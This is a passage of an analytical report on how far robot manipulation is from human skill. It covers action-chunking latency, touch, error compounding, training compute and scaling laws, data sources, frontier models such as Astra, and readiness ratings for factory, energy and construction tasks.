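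Black and colleagues compared real-time chunking with pausing and with two forms of averaging in 480 trials of six tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. They also added delays of 100 and 200 ms to imitate a larger model or a distant server. Real-time chunking lost no speed or accuracy, while robots that paused got steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging made the arms shake so violently at these delays that a safety system stopped them. Real-time chunking still helped when the researchers excluded the pauses from their timing, so it also reduced mistakes.

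All three authors work at Physical Intelligence, whose model they tested, but the comparison is fairly convincing because every method used the same model and robots. Real-time chunking had the small drawback of raising the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms.

Smooth movement is not the same as fast reaction. With the settings in these tests, the model looked at a new image only every half-second. A part that slipped just after one image would get a response after about 610 ms, hardly sooner than the 680 ms with pauses:

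500 + 109 = 609 ms

Starting each new chunk as soon as the last one was ready would reduce this to roughly 240 ms, but the graphics card would have to run constantly.

Three papers from 2026 address the remaining delay. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* concludes that a robot that waits for its model practically cannot run in real time, but that letting the robot move while the model computes makes mismatches between chunks worse. *FASTER* argues that earlier methods concentrated on smooth movement and often overlooked reaction speed, and it reports much faster reactions on real robots. *RAVEL* addresses the wait at the start of each chunk, when the model must encode the images and refine the whole list of actions before the robot gets its first one. Its policy continuously refines a moving queue of actions while the vision-language model updates its reading of the scene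 in the background. The policy also tracks how old that reading is.

### Keeping the model off the robot

A robot can also use remote computing power over a network. This avoids the limits on weight, battery and heat, and a data centre can serve several robots with each pass through a large model's weights. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes such a system, in which the robot sends images to a server and continues with its queued actions until new ones arrive.

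The network also adds delay. π0's developers measured 13 ms over a wired connection in ideal conditions, and Black and colleagues warn that the delay could easily exceed 20 ms in more realistic conditions. In their tests, the workstation was in the same building as the robot. A half-built power plant may have only a patchy mobile signal. If the connection failed, a robot with a 50-action chunk would have at most a second of planned movement left.

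Some functions, such as balance, therefore need to run on the robot itself. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives the example of an arm that has to stop very quickly when it detects a person nearby. If these functions run locally, the remote model can be slow or drop out for a while without causing an accident, though the work would stop.

With these remedies, slow computing alone is unlikely to hold robots back for decades. Small networks already handle the fastest corrections, and π0.5 lit a match despite a 300 ms delay. Slow computing still limits how large a model can be and how well it reacts to surprises, but quick reactions matter more for catching a swinging load than for tightening bolts.

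### Friction and soft materials

Even a model with no delay would have to deal with forces that it cannot see. To lift an object between two fingers, a robot needs to squeeze hard enough for friction to carry the weight:

grip force = weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

A one-kilogram steel fitting weighs about 10 newtons. To hold it between two fingers, each finger has to press with 10 newtons if the fitting is dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, and 25 newtons if it is oily, with a coefficient of 0.2. A camera may not show whether it is oily. A robot that always gripped hard enough for oily fittings would crack a thin plastic housing. People adjust their grip as they go because nerve endings in their fingers detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip.

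Soft objects add another difficulty because they can take so many shapes. Benjie Holson, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes, compares a wooden block, which can lie on one of six sides, with a towel, which can bunch up in countless ways. Robots trained on recorded demonstrations can now manage towels, partly because folding doesn't require much precision. Holson guesses from videos that such robots are accurate to one to three centimetres. That is good enough for laundry but not for pushing a stiff cable into a terminal. In the tests of π0.5, making a bed was the hardest of the six tasks, and the robot had particular trouble with the pillows.

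### Is touch necessary for dexterity?

Brooks has built robots for decades, including industrial ones with arms. In 2025 he argued that humanoids will not become dexterous by learning from video, as Figure and Tesla intended, because video does not record what a hand feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force.

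His best evidence is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled to turn one the right way and needed about four times as long. Her eyes, muscles and the rest of her hand still worked normally.

Brooks also doubts that enough data will solve the problem. AI learned to handle speech, images and text from huge datasets, but he argues that people had already worked out how to record and transmit each in a form that kept the important information. Telephone engineers, for example, knew which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. There is no comparable way to record a touch and play it back. According to an article on Robohub, robots have relied on cameras and laser sensors while avoiding contact, and they need physical exploration to gain human-level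 skill.

Developers may need to understand less about touch in advance than Brooks argues. He himself says that software finds a language model's tokens largely automatically. A robot policy might likewise learn which touch signals matter, given good enough sensors and enough recordings.

In the π0.5 tests, robots lit matches with simple two-finger grippers, and the description of the equipment mentions no touch sensors. They had up to 40 seconds to pick up the match and box, strike the match, light a candle and drop the match in a bowl. The woman with numb fingertips needed about 28 seconds for a shorter version of the task. Her result and the robots' both suggest that such work is possible without touch, but slower and more prone to mistakes. A factory might still use a robot that took four times as long as a worker if it cost less than a quarter as much per hour, at least for tasks where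 a dropped part does not matter.

Figure has since moved towards Brooks's position. Its newest robot has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. In the company's videos, it unscrews a bottle cap, picks a single pill out of an organiser and pushes exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. Figure says these tasks were previously out of reach. The videos support Brooks's view that touch matters but count against his doubts about learning, because a neural network uses the sensor signals directly. The only evidence is selected demonstrations, and Figure gives no success rates.

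Brooks expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest too, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it does not build humanoids. His forecast also depends on hardware. He reports that no one has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, a problem that better control software would not solve. In construction, this may be a more serious obstacle than control, because dust, rain and rough materials would wear out delicate sensors faster than laboratory use does.

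### Small errors in long tasks

A robot can be good at each step of a job and still often fail to finish it. If every step has to succeed and failures are independent, the chances multiply:

chance of finishing = (chance per step)^(number of steps)

0.99^20 = 0.82

So 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time all succeed 82% of the time. Longer tasks need much greater reliability.

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
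|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 61 | 4% | 54% | 94% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 61% |

The row for 61 steps matches a demonstration by Figure, in which a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes. Figure presents the run as fully autonomous, while The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* calls it a notable improvement if no one intervened. Even if it was fully autonomous, one run is little evidence of reliability. A robot that got each action right 95% of the time and couldn't recover from errors would finish about one attempt in 23. To finish 95% of attempts, it would need to get each action right more than 99.9% of the time.

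Robots finish long tasks considerably more often if they can recover from failures. If a robot with 99% reliability detected half of its failures and could retry each of those steps once, its success rate per step would rise to 99.5%, and it would finish 20 steps 90% of the time. If it detected every failure, it would finish 99.8% of the time. π0.5 often retries after a failure, and Figure says its robot also has some ability to recover. But retrying can't fix a burned match or a cable cut too short. In the π0.5 tests, lighting the candle was the only task that did not allow retries, and real-time chunking clearly improved the final score there. In most of the other tasks, robots that paused could often reach a similar score by retrying.

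The formula can also be too optimistic, because mistakes are not always independent. A robot that sets one part down slightly crooked has to pick up the next from an awkward angle, and its training data may contain few examples of that situation. If each of 20 steps makes the existing error 10% larger and adds another millimetre, the total grows to 57 millimetres. If the robot instead corrects half of the existing error at each step before adding the new millimetre, the total never reaches 2 millimetres. Measuring from a fixed reference also keeps errors from accumulating. For example, an installer can keep a row of solar panels straight by measuring each one from a string line rather than from the previous panel.

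Factories can build checks into the production line, for example by weighing or photographing each part before it moves on. On a building site, though, a loose wire may go unnoticed until someone has closed the wall and turned on the power.

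## How much more training compute robots might need

More training might make robots reliable enough to finish a job with 500 steps, but nobody knows how much more they would need. Researchers have compared robot policies with frontier models, estimated how much computing a human brain does while it learns, and measured how quickly robots' error rates fall with more training. None of these results directly measures how much training a robot would need to learn an electrician's skills.

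Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 followed by 23 zeros.

### The hundredfold gap

Epoch AI estimates that in August 2025, the largest manipulation models had used about 1% as much training compute as frontier models. It found 26 models that developers had tested on real manipulation tasks, and fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the largest of their time.

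| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (robot) | April 2025 | 6 × 10²² |
| Helix (robot) | February 2025 | 9 × 10²² |
| GR00T-N1.5 (robot) | June 2025 | 6 × 10²³ |
| Cosmos-Predict1-7B, adapted for robots | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (general-purpose) | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (general-purpose) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Most of the compute in the robot rows comes from earlier training that the robot developers did not do themselves. If a model's weights affect what the robot does, Epoch AI counts all the training those weights ever received. The total for RT-2, a VLA from Google DeepMind, therefore includes training for the vision-language model it started from and for the separate image and language models used to build that one. Counting this earlier training is reasonable because a robot that can already recognise a cable does not have to learn to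 do so from demonstrations.

Training specifically for robots uses much less compute. Epoch AI could separate it for ten of the models, and the largest amount was about 10²³ FLOP, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5. The trend for frontier models was more than 2,000 times higher. If robots lack skill in moving things rather than recognising them, this may be the more relevant gap.

Epoch AI's trend for robots rose from 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the start of 2018 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, which gives:

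growth per year = (2.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.7 × 10¹⁹)^(1 ÷ 7.6) = 4.5

At that rate, robot models would be trained with a hundred times as much compute after about three years. That would match the compute used for the frontier models of 2025, but not those of 2028, since frontier compute has grown about as fast.

Growth had also slowed by the end of the data. RT-2 used 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP in July 2023, and the largest robot model of June 2025 used only 2.5 times as much. A hundredfold rise at that pace would take almost ten years. The systems with the largest total in the data, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, date from 2022 and used an unmodified language model to plan for a robot.

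Robots might need ten times as much compute as they use now, ten thousand times as much, or the same amount with better data, so the hundredfold gap shouldn't be read as an estimate of what they need. Epoch AI points out that many of the strongest manipulation models come from laboratories that also train much larger frontier models. Those laboratories could train bigger robot models, and they probably don't because they don't expect the extra compute to help much yet. If better data or hardware changed that, they could scale up quickly with chips they already own.

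Epoch AI left many models out of this comparison, including Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute even to within a factor of about 30. It looked for larger robot training runs in July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of any, but developers have collected far more robot data since then.

### What the brain suggests

A person learns to use their hands with a known amount of time and a roughly known brain, so the brain offers another estimate. Erdil treats each firing of a synapse as about one operation:

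100 trillion synapses × 1 to 100 firings a second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second × 1 billion seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP

A billion seconds is a little over 30 years. By that age, most people can drive, cook and pack a suitcase, and some can wire a house. The training compute for GR00T-N1.5 and RT-2 is already within this range, and π0.5's is just below it. GPT-4's exceeded it in 2023.

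The range also covers everything else a person learns in 30 years, including language. A four-year apprenticeship at 2,000 hours a year is about 29 million seconds of work, which comes to between 3 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The apprentice has already spent a childhood handling things, but a robot model also starts with a lot of earlier training.

If the estimate is about right, a shortage of compute does not explain why robots are clumsy. This fits Erdil's view that the brain has better algorithms. He suggests the brain may do well with limited data by using only a small part of its huge network at a time and by directing effort where it is most useful.

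The number of recorded hours no longer supports what might seem the more obvious explanation, a lack of data. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 175,000 waking hours by age 30. The robotics company Generalist had half a million hours of recordings by April 2026, almost three times as many. But a person's hours contain much more to learn from. A child feels what she touches, chooses what to try next, and finds out immediately when a cup is too full. Recordings of other people's hands contain little of this.

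The brain estimate therefore shows that some learning method can produce skilled hand control with 10²⁵ FLOP or less, but developers may not find that method soon. The estimate also leaves out the long evolution of the brain's design. A developer whose algorithms are worse than the brain's may need a thousand times as much compute.

### How scaling laws work

Developers of language models found that errors fall in a regular way as models grow, and that they could use small training runs to predict the results of large ones. Researchers call such a pattern a scaling law. For robots, a common form is:

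error rate = (A ÷ D)^a + E

D is the amount of training data, A is a constant, and E is the error that would remain even with unlimited data. The exponent a sets how quickly the error falls as data increases. If a is 0.217 and E is zero, each tenfold increase in data cuts the current error rate by 39%. The same formula works with compute or model size in place of data.

In the first broad attempt to measure these exponents for robots, Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, went through 327 papers. Only 13% of them compared different amounts of data, compute or model size. The table shows how much more of each input it would take to halve the error rate at the median exponent. (Sartor and Thompson call this doubling performance.)

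| Input | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve errors |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.217 | 24-fold |
| Model size | 0.172 | 56-fold |
| Compute | 0.105 | 736-fold |

The compute estimate is very weak. All 24 measurements behind it come from one paper, whose largest training run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute used for GR00T-N1.5's robot training. The estimate also depends on the choice of average. Halving errors takes 137 times as much compute with the mean exponent instead of the median, but only ten times as much with the mean exponent for pretraining alone.

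The fits are less impressive than they look. Sartor and Thompson report that the curve explains 93% of the variation in a typical data study, compared with 60% for a straight line. But they included studies with as few as three data points, and a curve with three adjustable numbers, like theirs, can often pass exactly through three points. They also warn that many robot studies test on tasks that overlap with the training data.

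At the mean exponents, halving errors takes about 6 times as much data on tasks the robot has practised, but almost 90 times as much on tasks it has not. Robots on building sites must handle unfamiliar tasks, so construction may need far more data than a factory that repeats the same job. However, the variety of the data may matter more than the volume. Sartor and Thompson cite work by Lin and colleagues in which errors fell much faster as the number of different objects and places grew. At the rates in that work, halving errors takes only two to five times as much variety.

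Taken literally, the median data exponent would make reliable robots almost impossible. The best result in each study averaged 67% success. Going from there to 99% means cutting errors 33-fold:

33^(1 ÷ 0.217) = 10 million times as much data

No one could collect that much. But Generalist reports 99% success on several tasks, which suggests that developers have found ways to improve faster than this curve predicts.

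### Newer results from companies

The largest recent scaling experiments come from companies that sell robots or robot models. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described models trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company trained versions of its model on different shares of this data, then adapted each version to 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. Training on more of the data reduced errors on all 16 sets, and the improvement followed a power law like the one above, but without the term E.

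The benefit of more data also depended on model size. Generalist's 1-billion-parameter models soon stopped improving as it added data, while those with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving. Someone who tested only the small models could have concluded that more data didn't help.

Most of these results measure how well the model predicts the next movement in a recording. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a robot will finish a job, because a tiny error can still make a plug miss its socket. Generalist also tested real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching, and found that more early training raised success rates. But the company did not publish the exponent or its compute in FLOP, so outsiders cannot calculate how much more training a given task would need.

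Generalist's next model, GEN-1, followed in April 2026. The company reports average success of 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without early training. Each task needed about an hour of data from the robot. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach this level on every task the company tried, and that some jobs require higher reliability.

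More data can explain only a small part of this improvement. Failures fell from 36% to 1% while the dataset grew from 270,000 hours to a little over 500,000. At Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, doubling the data would remove only about 14% of errors. Generalist lists other changes, including better training methods, learning from the robot's own attempts, and new ways of running the model. Its result therefore supports the idea that algorithms can improve quickly more than it supports a scaling law.

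In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that had trained continuously for more than eight months. Engineers can put a single recorded demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, into the model's short-term memory, and the robot attempts the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After a few training steps on five minutes of demonstrations, it succeeded 83% of the time. These tasks are short and simple, and a robot with an 83% success rate on each step would rarely finish a 20-step job. But if a site supervisor could show a robot once how to handle a new connector, instead of arranging hundreds of demonstrations, robots would be much easier to use on varied work.

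Xiaomi (2026) found similar scaling. It trained a robot model on 100,000 hours of recordings, and prediction errors fell steadily as data and model size grew. According to 三北 (2026), in *小米扔深水炸弹*, the experiments behind this claim ranged from 2,500 to 20,000 hours and from 2 billion to 10 billion parameters. Real robots also became more successful at tidying shoe cabinets and packing school bags in unfamiliar homes. Xiaomi has released the model and code, so other laboratories can check at least some of these results.

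Given these results, larger models and datasets will probably keep improving robots for a while. It is unclear from them where the improvement will stop, and household and packing tasks do not include most of the work done on a building site.

### How many robot-hours a large run would need

Xiaomi blames scarce data, more than anything else, for limiting the size of robot models. A standard approximation shows why:

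training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A developer with more compute can therefore train a larger model, train it on more data, or both.

There is no agreed number of tokens in an hour of robot recordings. Suppose that it is a million, or about 280 a second, which leaves room for a few compressed images and the robot's movements. A run the size of Grok 4's would then need:

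tokens = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1 trillion parameters) = 83 trillion

83 trillion tokens ÷ 1 million an hour = 83 million hours

| Model size | Tokens | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 12,000 trillion | 12 billion |
| 100 billion parameters | 830 trillion | 830 million |
| 1 trillion parameters | 83 trillion | 83 million |

Generalist's half a million hours are less than 1% of even the smallest figure. A model with 7 billion parameters could train on all of them once with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or one part in 24,000 of Grok 4's training compute. This shortage of data limits how much compute is useful. A developer can use more by repeating the data or training a larger model, but repetition eventually stops helping, and a trillion-parameter model is too large to run on a robot.

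The number of hours needed depends on the assumed number of tokens per hour. At 10 million tokens per hour, the trillion-parameter model would need only 8.3 million hours. But most of the extra tokens would come from images almost identical to the previous ones, so the model might learn little from them.

The same assumption can be used to estimate roughly whether training runs have grown since Epoch AI's comparison. Generalist said in 2025 that it could process 60,000 hours (6.85 years) of recordings per day of training. Eight months at that rate would cover 14 million hours, or nearly 30 passes through half a million hours. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the largest robot-specific effort Epoch AI found. The true figure for GEN-1.5 could easily be ten times higher or lower, but robot-specific training runs have probably grown since the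 2025 comparison.

Robot models may also need much less compute than a frontier-scale run. If both the model and its data grew tenfold, compute would grow a hundredfold, and Generalist would need 5 million hours of data instead of 50 million. It was collecting over 10,000 hours a week in late 2025. At that rate, the extra 4.5 million hours would take almost nine years to collect, or a little over three if the rate doubled every year.

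### The robot data gap

Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the difference between the amount of data for language models and for robots the "robot data gap". It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* says a quick reading of his argument suggests that robots would need tens to hundreds of thousands of years to collect as much data as language models have. Physical Intelligence recorded about 10,000 hours of data in a year for its first model, π0.

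If a language model trains on 15 trillion tokens and each token is three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 86,000 years to read it all. Half a million hours of robot data is 57 years, so by this measure the language model has about 1,500 times as much data.

But counting in years exaggerates the gap, because an hour of reading contains about 20,000 tokens, while an hour of robot data contains a million under the assumption above. Half a million hours of robot data is therefore 0.5 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the language model's 15 trillion. The actual gap depends on how much a robot can learn from an hour of recordings. Text leaves out most of what people already know, while a video of someone tightening a bolt shows nearly the same scene for a minute.

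Goldberg's argument is strongest on where the data would come from. People wrote the text on the internet for their own reasons, and AI developers got it almost free. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). No comparable store of robot movements exists, so someone has to pay for each hour of robot data.

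Measuring the gap in years is also misleading because many robots can record data at once. One robot would need 86,000 years to fill the gap, but 100,000 robots would need less than a year. *It Can Think* mentions larger fleets and simulation among the ways to get the data faster. The harder problem is paying for those robots and giving them enough different tasks.

### Where the data could come from

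The table shows what it would take to get the 83 million hours for a trillion-parameter model from each source. It assumes that teleoperators work 2,000 hours a year and robots run 20 hours a day.

| Source | What 83 million hours would take | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 42,000 people and their robots for a year | slow, clumsy and expensive |
| Video of people working | $7 billion to $9.5 billion | no record of the robot's movements |
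| Simulation | mostly computing power | unrealistic friction and contact |
| Working robots | 11,000 robots for a year | repetitive work |

Teleoperation gives the robot examples that match its own body. But Potter notes that operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate. Potter also notes that apparently only a fraction of the recordings are useful. If one hour in four were usable, the project would need about 170,000 operators. The data also fits only one kind of robot, and 三北 points out that a different arm or even a new camera position can make old recordings less useful.

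Video of people working is cheaper and more varied. An unnamed expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*. The table uses the sum, converted at 7 yuan to the dollar. A large technology company could pay that, but a start-up could not.

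Besides the lack of touch that Brooks objects to, the main difficulty is that a video does not show which joint movements would let a robot do the same thing. NVIDIA tried to infer the missing actions by training a model on 44,000 hours of first-person video to work out what changed from one moment to the next, then adapting it to a particular robot (The Decoder, *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*). EgoScale, another project that learned from human video, still needed matching demonstrations by people and robots, and further training on the robot.

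Generalist and Xiaomi record hand movements directly with wearable devices or handheld grippers. This keeps much of the precision of teleoperation without requiring a robot for every worker. All the early training data for GEN-1 came from people, and the robot's own data came only at the end. If this keeps working, an electrician could produce training data while doing her normal job, though she might reasonably ask to be paid for it.

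Generalist's 2025 announcement that robotics was "no longer limited by data" is hard to accept as a general claim. The company had shown that it could collect data faster than earlier projects, but also that its models were still improving as the data grew, so data still limited them to some degree. The claim is more plausible for folding boxes than for wiring substations, where there are fewer workers to record and recordings may contain little information about the forces involved.

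### Simulation can turn computing power into data

Figure taught its robot to walk in simulation, where a robot can fall a million times without breaking anything. The program rewarded successful attempts, and the resulting policy worked on a real robot. According to Understanding AI, Figure said it could produce years of simulated experience in a few hours.

Simulations can also include robots that nobody has built. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots that were not in its training. If the same approach worked for arms and hands, recordings that fit only one machine would be less of a problem for developers.

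Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects, because a foot mostly meets the ground in a few predictable ways, while a cable bends, rubs against an edge and springs back. ameliakmichael notes that friction is hard to simulate accurately, so developers usually add real data when they train robots to handle delicate objects. A policy that learned to rely on an error in the simulation could fail when the robot handles a real cable.

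Companies are trying to build better simulations from real scenes. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many adjustable virtual versions, so a robot can practise with different objects, lighting and clutter. NVIDIA's model instead learns to generate the video a robot would see after each movement. It runs at 10 frames a second and stays stable for over a minute, which is long enough to practise a short task such as inserting a plug, but too short for a long one such as building a wall.

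In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, roboticist Kyle Vedder predicts that robots will follow the same path as language models, first imitating large numbers of examples and then improving through trial and error in simulation. He argues that web text worked so well partly because almost every page added something new. This is a problem for factory robots, because a machine that folds the same box 100,000 times produces plenty of data but little that is new.

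If simulation works, training robots will take more compute than Epoch AI's comparison suggests, because the comparison leaves out the compute used to generate data. NVIDIA used its Cosmos models to make training data for GR00T-N1, and the largest of those models took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 30 times as much as the largest robot-specific training effort. Developers would then be short of compute instead of data, and a compute shortage is easier to fix with money.

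### Learning from robots at work

Robots whose work covers their cost could collect data at almost no extra cost. About 11,000 of them working 20 hours a day would produce 83 million hours of data in a year, and about 16,000 humanoids were made worldwide in 2025. But firms would have to buy the robots before the robots had learned much, as Erdil's argument about wide use implies.

Developers can start with jobs that need little skill, such as moving boxes, and use the data to train robots for harder ones. This may work well in warehouses, but it helps less with construction, because moving boxes teaches a robot little about cutting pipes. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than volume, so a fleet of robots spread across 100 trades would be far more useful than a larger fleet in a single warehouse.

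Fleet data includes the robots' own mistakes, which most recordings lack. A skilled electrician rarely drops a connector, so a policy trained only to copy her may not be able to retrieve one from behind a cabinet. A robot that has dropped hundreds can learn to retrieve them, if a person or an automated check tells it when it has succeeded.

### Could frontier models make the estimates irrelevant?

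In August 2026, ameliakmichael argued that a sufficiently good frontier model might improve robots without the usual increase in demonstrations and robot model size. It could control robots itself or direct smaller policies. It might also build realistic simulations, infer the missing actions in existing videos, or invent better training methods. Some of these routes might need little new real-world data. Scaling laws for robots would then underestimate how quickly robots improve, because those laws describe only the current method.

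Language models have helped to control robots since at least 2022, when Google presented SayCan. Its language model could work out the steps for cleaning up a spill, such as finding a rag and going to the spill, while other software handled the movements. Anthropic's models also worked far better when they controlled a robot arm through a vision-language-action model (VLA) than when they moved it directly.

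OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has narrowed that gap. After its release in September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The fifth attempt was remarkably good. Astra also briefly led the robotics benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. Unlike earlier general-purpose models, it can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to.

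The benchmark result is less impressive when broken down by task. RoboDojo's simulated test has 42 tasks, and Astra did best on those that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that need precision, which may include putting tubes into a rack. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that a few more tasks of the kind Astra finds hard could have put another model first. Precision matters more for wiring a building than the ability to arrange numbers does.

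Astra also pauses for several seconds before each movement, which is acceptable when painting a picture but too slow when a panel is slipping. Like other frontier models, Astra is far too large to run on a robot. Researchers disagree about whether such limits will last. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks that one large model could eventually reason and move well, while Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will replace everything else.

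Under Epoch AI's counting rule, a robot arm directly controlled by Astra would count as a robot model with all of Astra's training compute. This could eliminate the hundredfold gap in training compute even though the arm still could not catch a falling screwdriver, which is a good reason not to use the gap to measure how much robots still need to improve.

Frontier models may change how robots are trained more than how they are controlled. *Understanding Robots* predicts that roboticists will use Astra to create simulated environments and training data. If the simulations were accurate enough, a laboratory could train a new policy within weeks of a frontier model's release, without years of demonstrations. That would greatly strengthen the case for a short lag.

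ameliakmichael is careful not to predict this. Coding agents have become very useful in other fields but have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, which may mean that there is no substitute for slow data collection in the real world. A frontier model cannot look up how much force makes a particular brand of plastic clip snap if nobody has measured it. She also thinks that ordinary VLAs could reach human-level skill soon through more training alone, in which case help from frontier models would hardly matter.

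## What robots can do today in factories, energy and construction

Robots are much closer to human skill at some tasks than at others. Some already pick mixed goods in warehouses or inspect undersea cables for paying customers, while others have managed only a small part of assembling a flat-pack shelf with a screwdriver. Videos hide much of this difference because a company can show only the one attempt that worked. It is more useful to know whether a customer is paying for the work and who counted the failures.

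### Five levels of readiness

In their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks: five industrial, six household and three in navigation. For each one they looked at reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer to new objects and places. They judged whichever robot did the task best, whether it was a humanoid, an arm or a drone, and placed the task at one of five levels:

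- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have most of the necessary skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do real work in a limited area or role.
- **Production deployment:** robots work commercially, have proven their economic value, and meet the safety and quality standards of the field.

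The industrial tasks range from the lowest level to the highest.

| Industrial task | Rating, February 2026 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch work in real warehouses |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | a Figure humanoid sorted for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95% |
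| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Significant limits in lab | a robot plugged in four types of rigid connector at easily reached ports, taking 27 seconds each |
| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | robots have inserted keys, earphones and shoelaces, mostly 3 to 5 times slower than people |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | a robot positioned one type of plank while a person drove the screws |

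Vulcan is a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage compartments at close to human speed. It can handle a book or a bag of sweets, and it calls a person when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. These are informed estimates, not measurements, but firms would probably not keep using robots that failed much more often.

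Digit, a humanoid warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, has also gone beyond demonstrations. It has moved over 100,000 plastic totes for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). GXO and Apptronik, another humanoid maker, have agreed to aim for up to 1,000 robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). That plan depends on successful trials.

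Package sorting is harder than moving totes because the packages vary. In Figure's uncut one-hour video, the robot pushed cardboard boxes along quickly but spread out plastic packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes. It was about a quarter as fast as an average worker. Rivière and Denain thought the robot was good enough for limited real use, but knew of no warehouse that used it.

The ratings for insertion may already be slightly out of date. Xiaomi's humanoids have handled flexible car parts in a factory, and Generalist reports 99% success at packing phones. Physical Intelligence's robot learned to turn a key using only cameras. The roboticist who had set this task as a challenge told Scientific American that he had expected it to need force sensors, but that more demonstrations were apparently enough. Even so, the company's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time across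 his set of challenges. The robot had also probably trained on that particular lock, because it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole.

A factory can sometimes use a skill long before robots have mastered it in general. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. But CATL can present each pack in the same position with the socket in plain view. The rating describes less controlled work, such as that of an electrician, who often has to reach into a cramped cabinet.

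### Why transfer matters more than speed

Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, yet Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This is a good argument for the faster robots. One that takes four times as long as a worker, like Figure's package sorter, could do nearly as much in a year as a full-time employee who works 2,000 hours:

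20 hours a day × 350 days ÷ 4 = 1,750 worker-hours

A robot that took ten times as long as a worker would do only 700 worker-hours of work, so it would have to be very cheap. Slow robots are also poorly suited to assembly lines, where a delay at one station delays the others.

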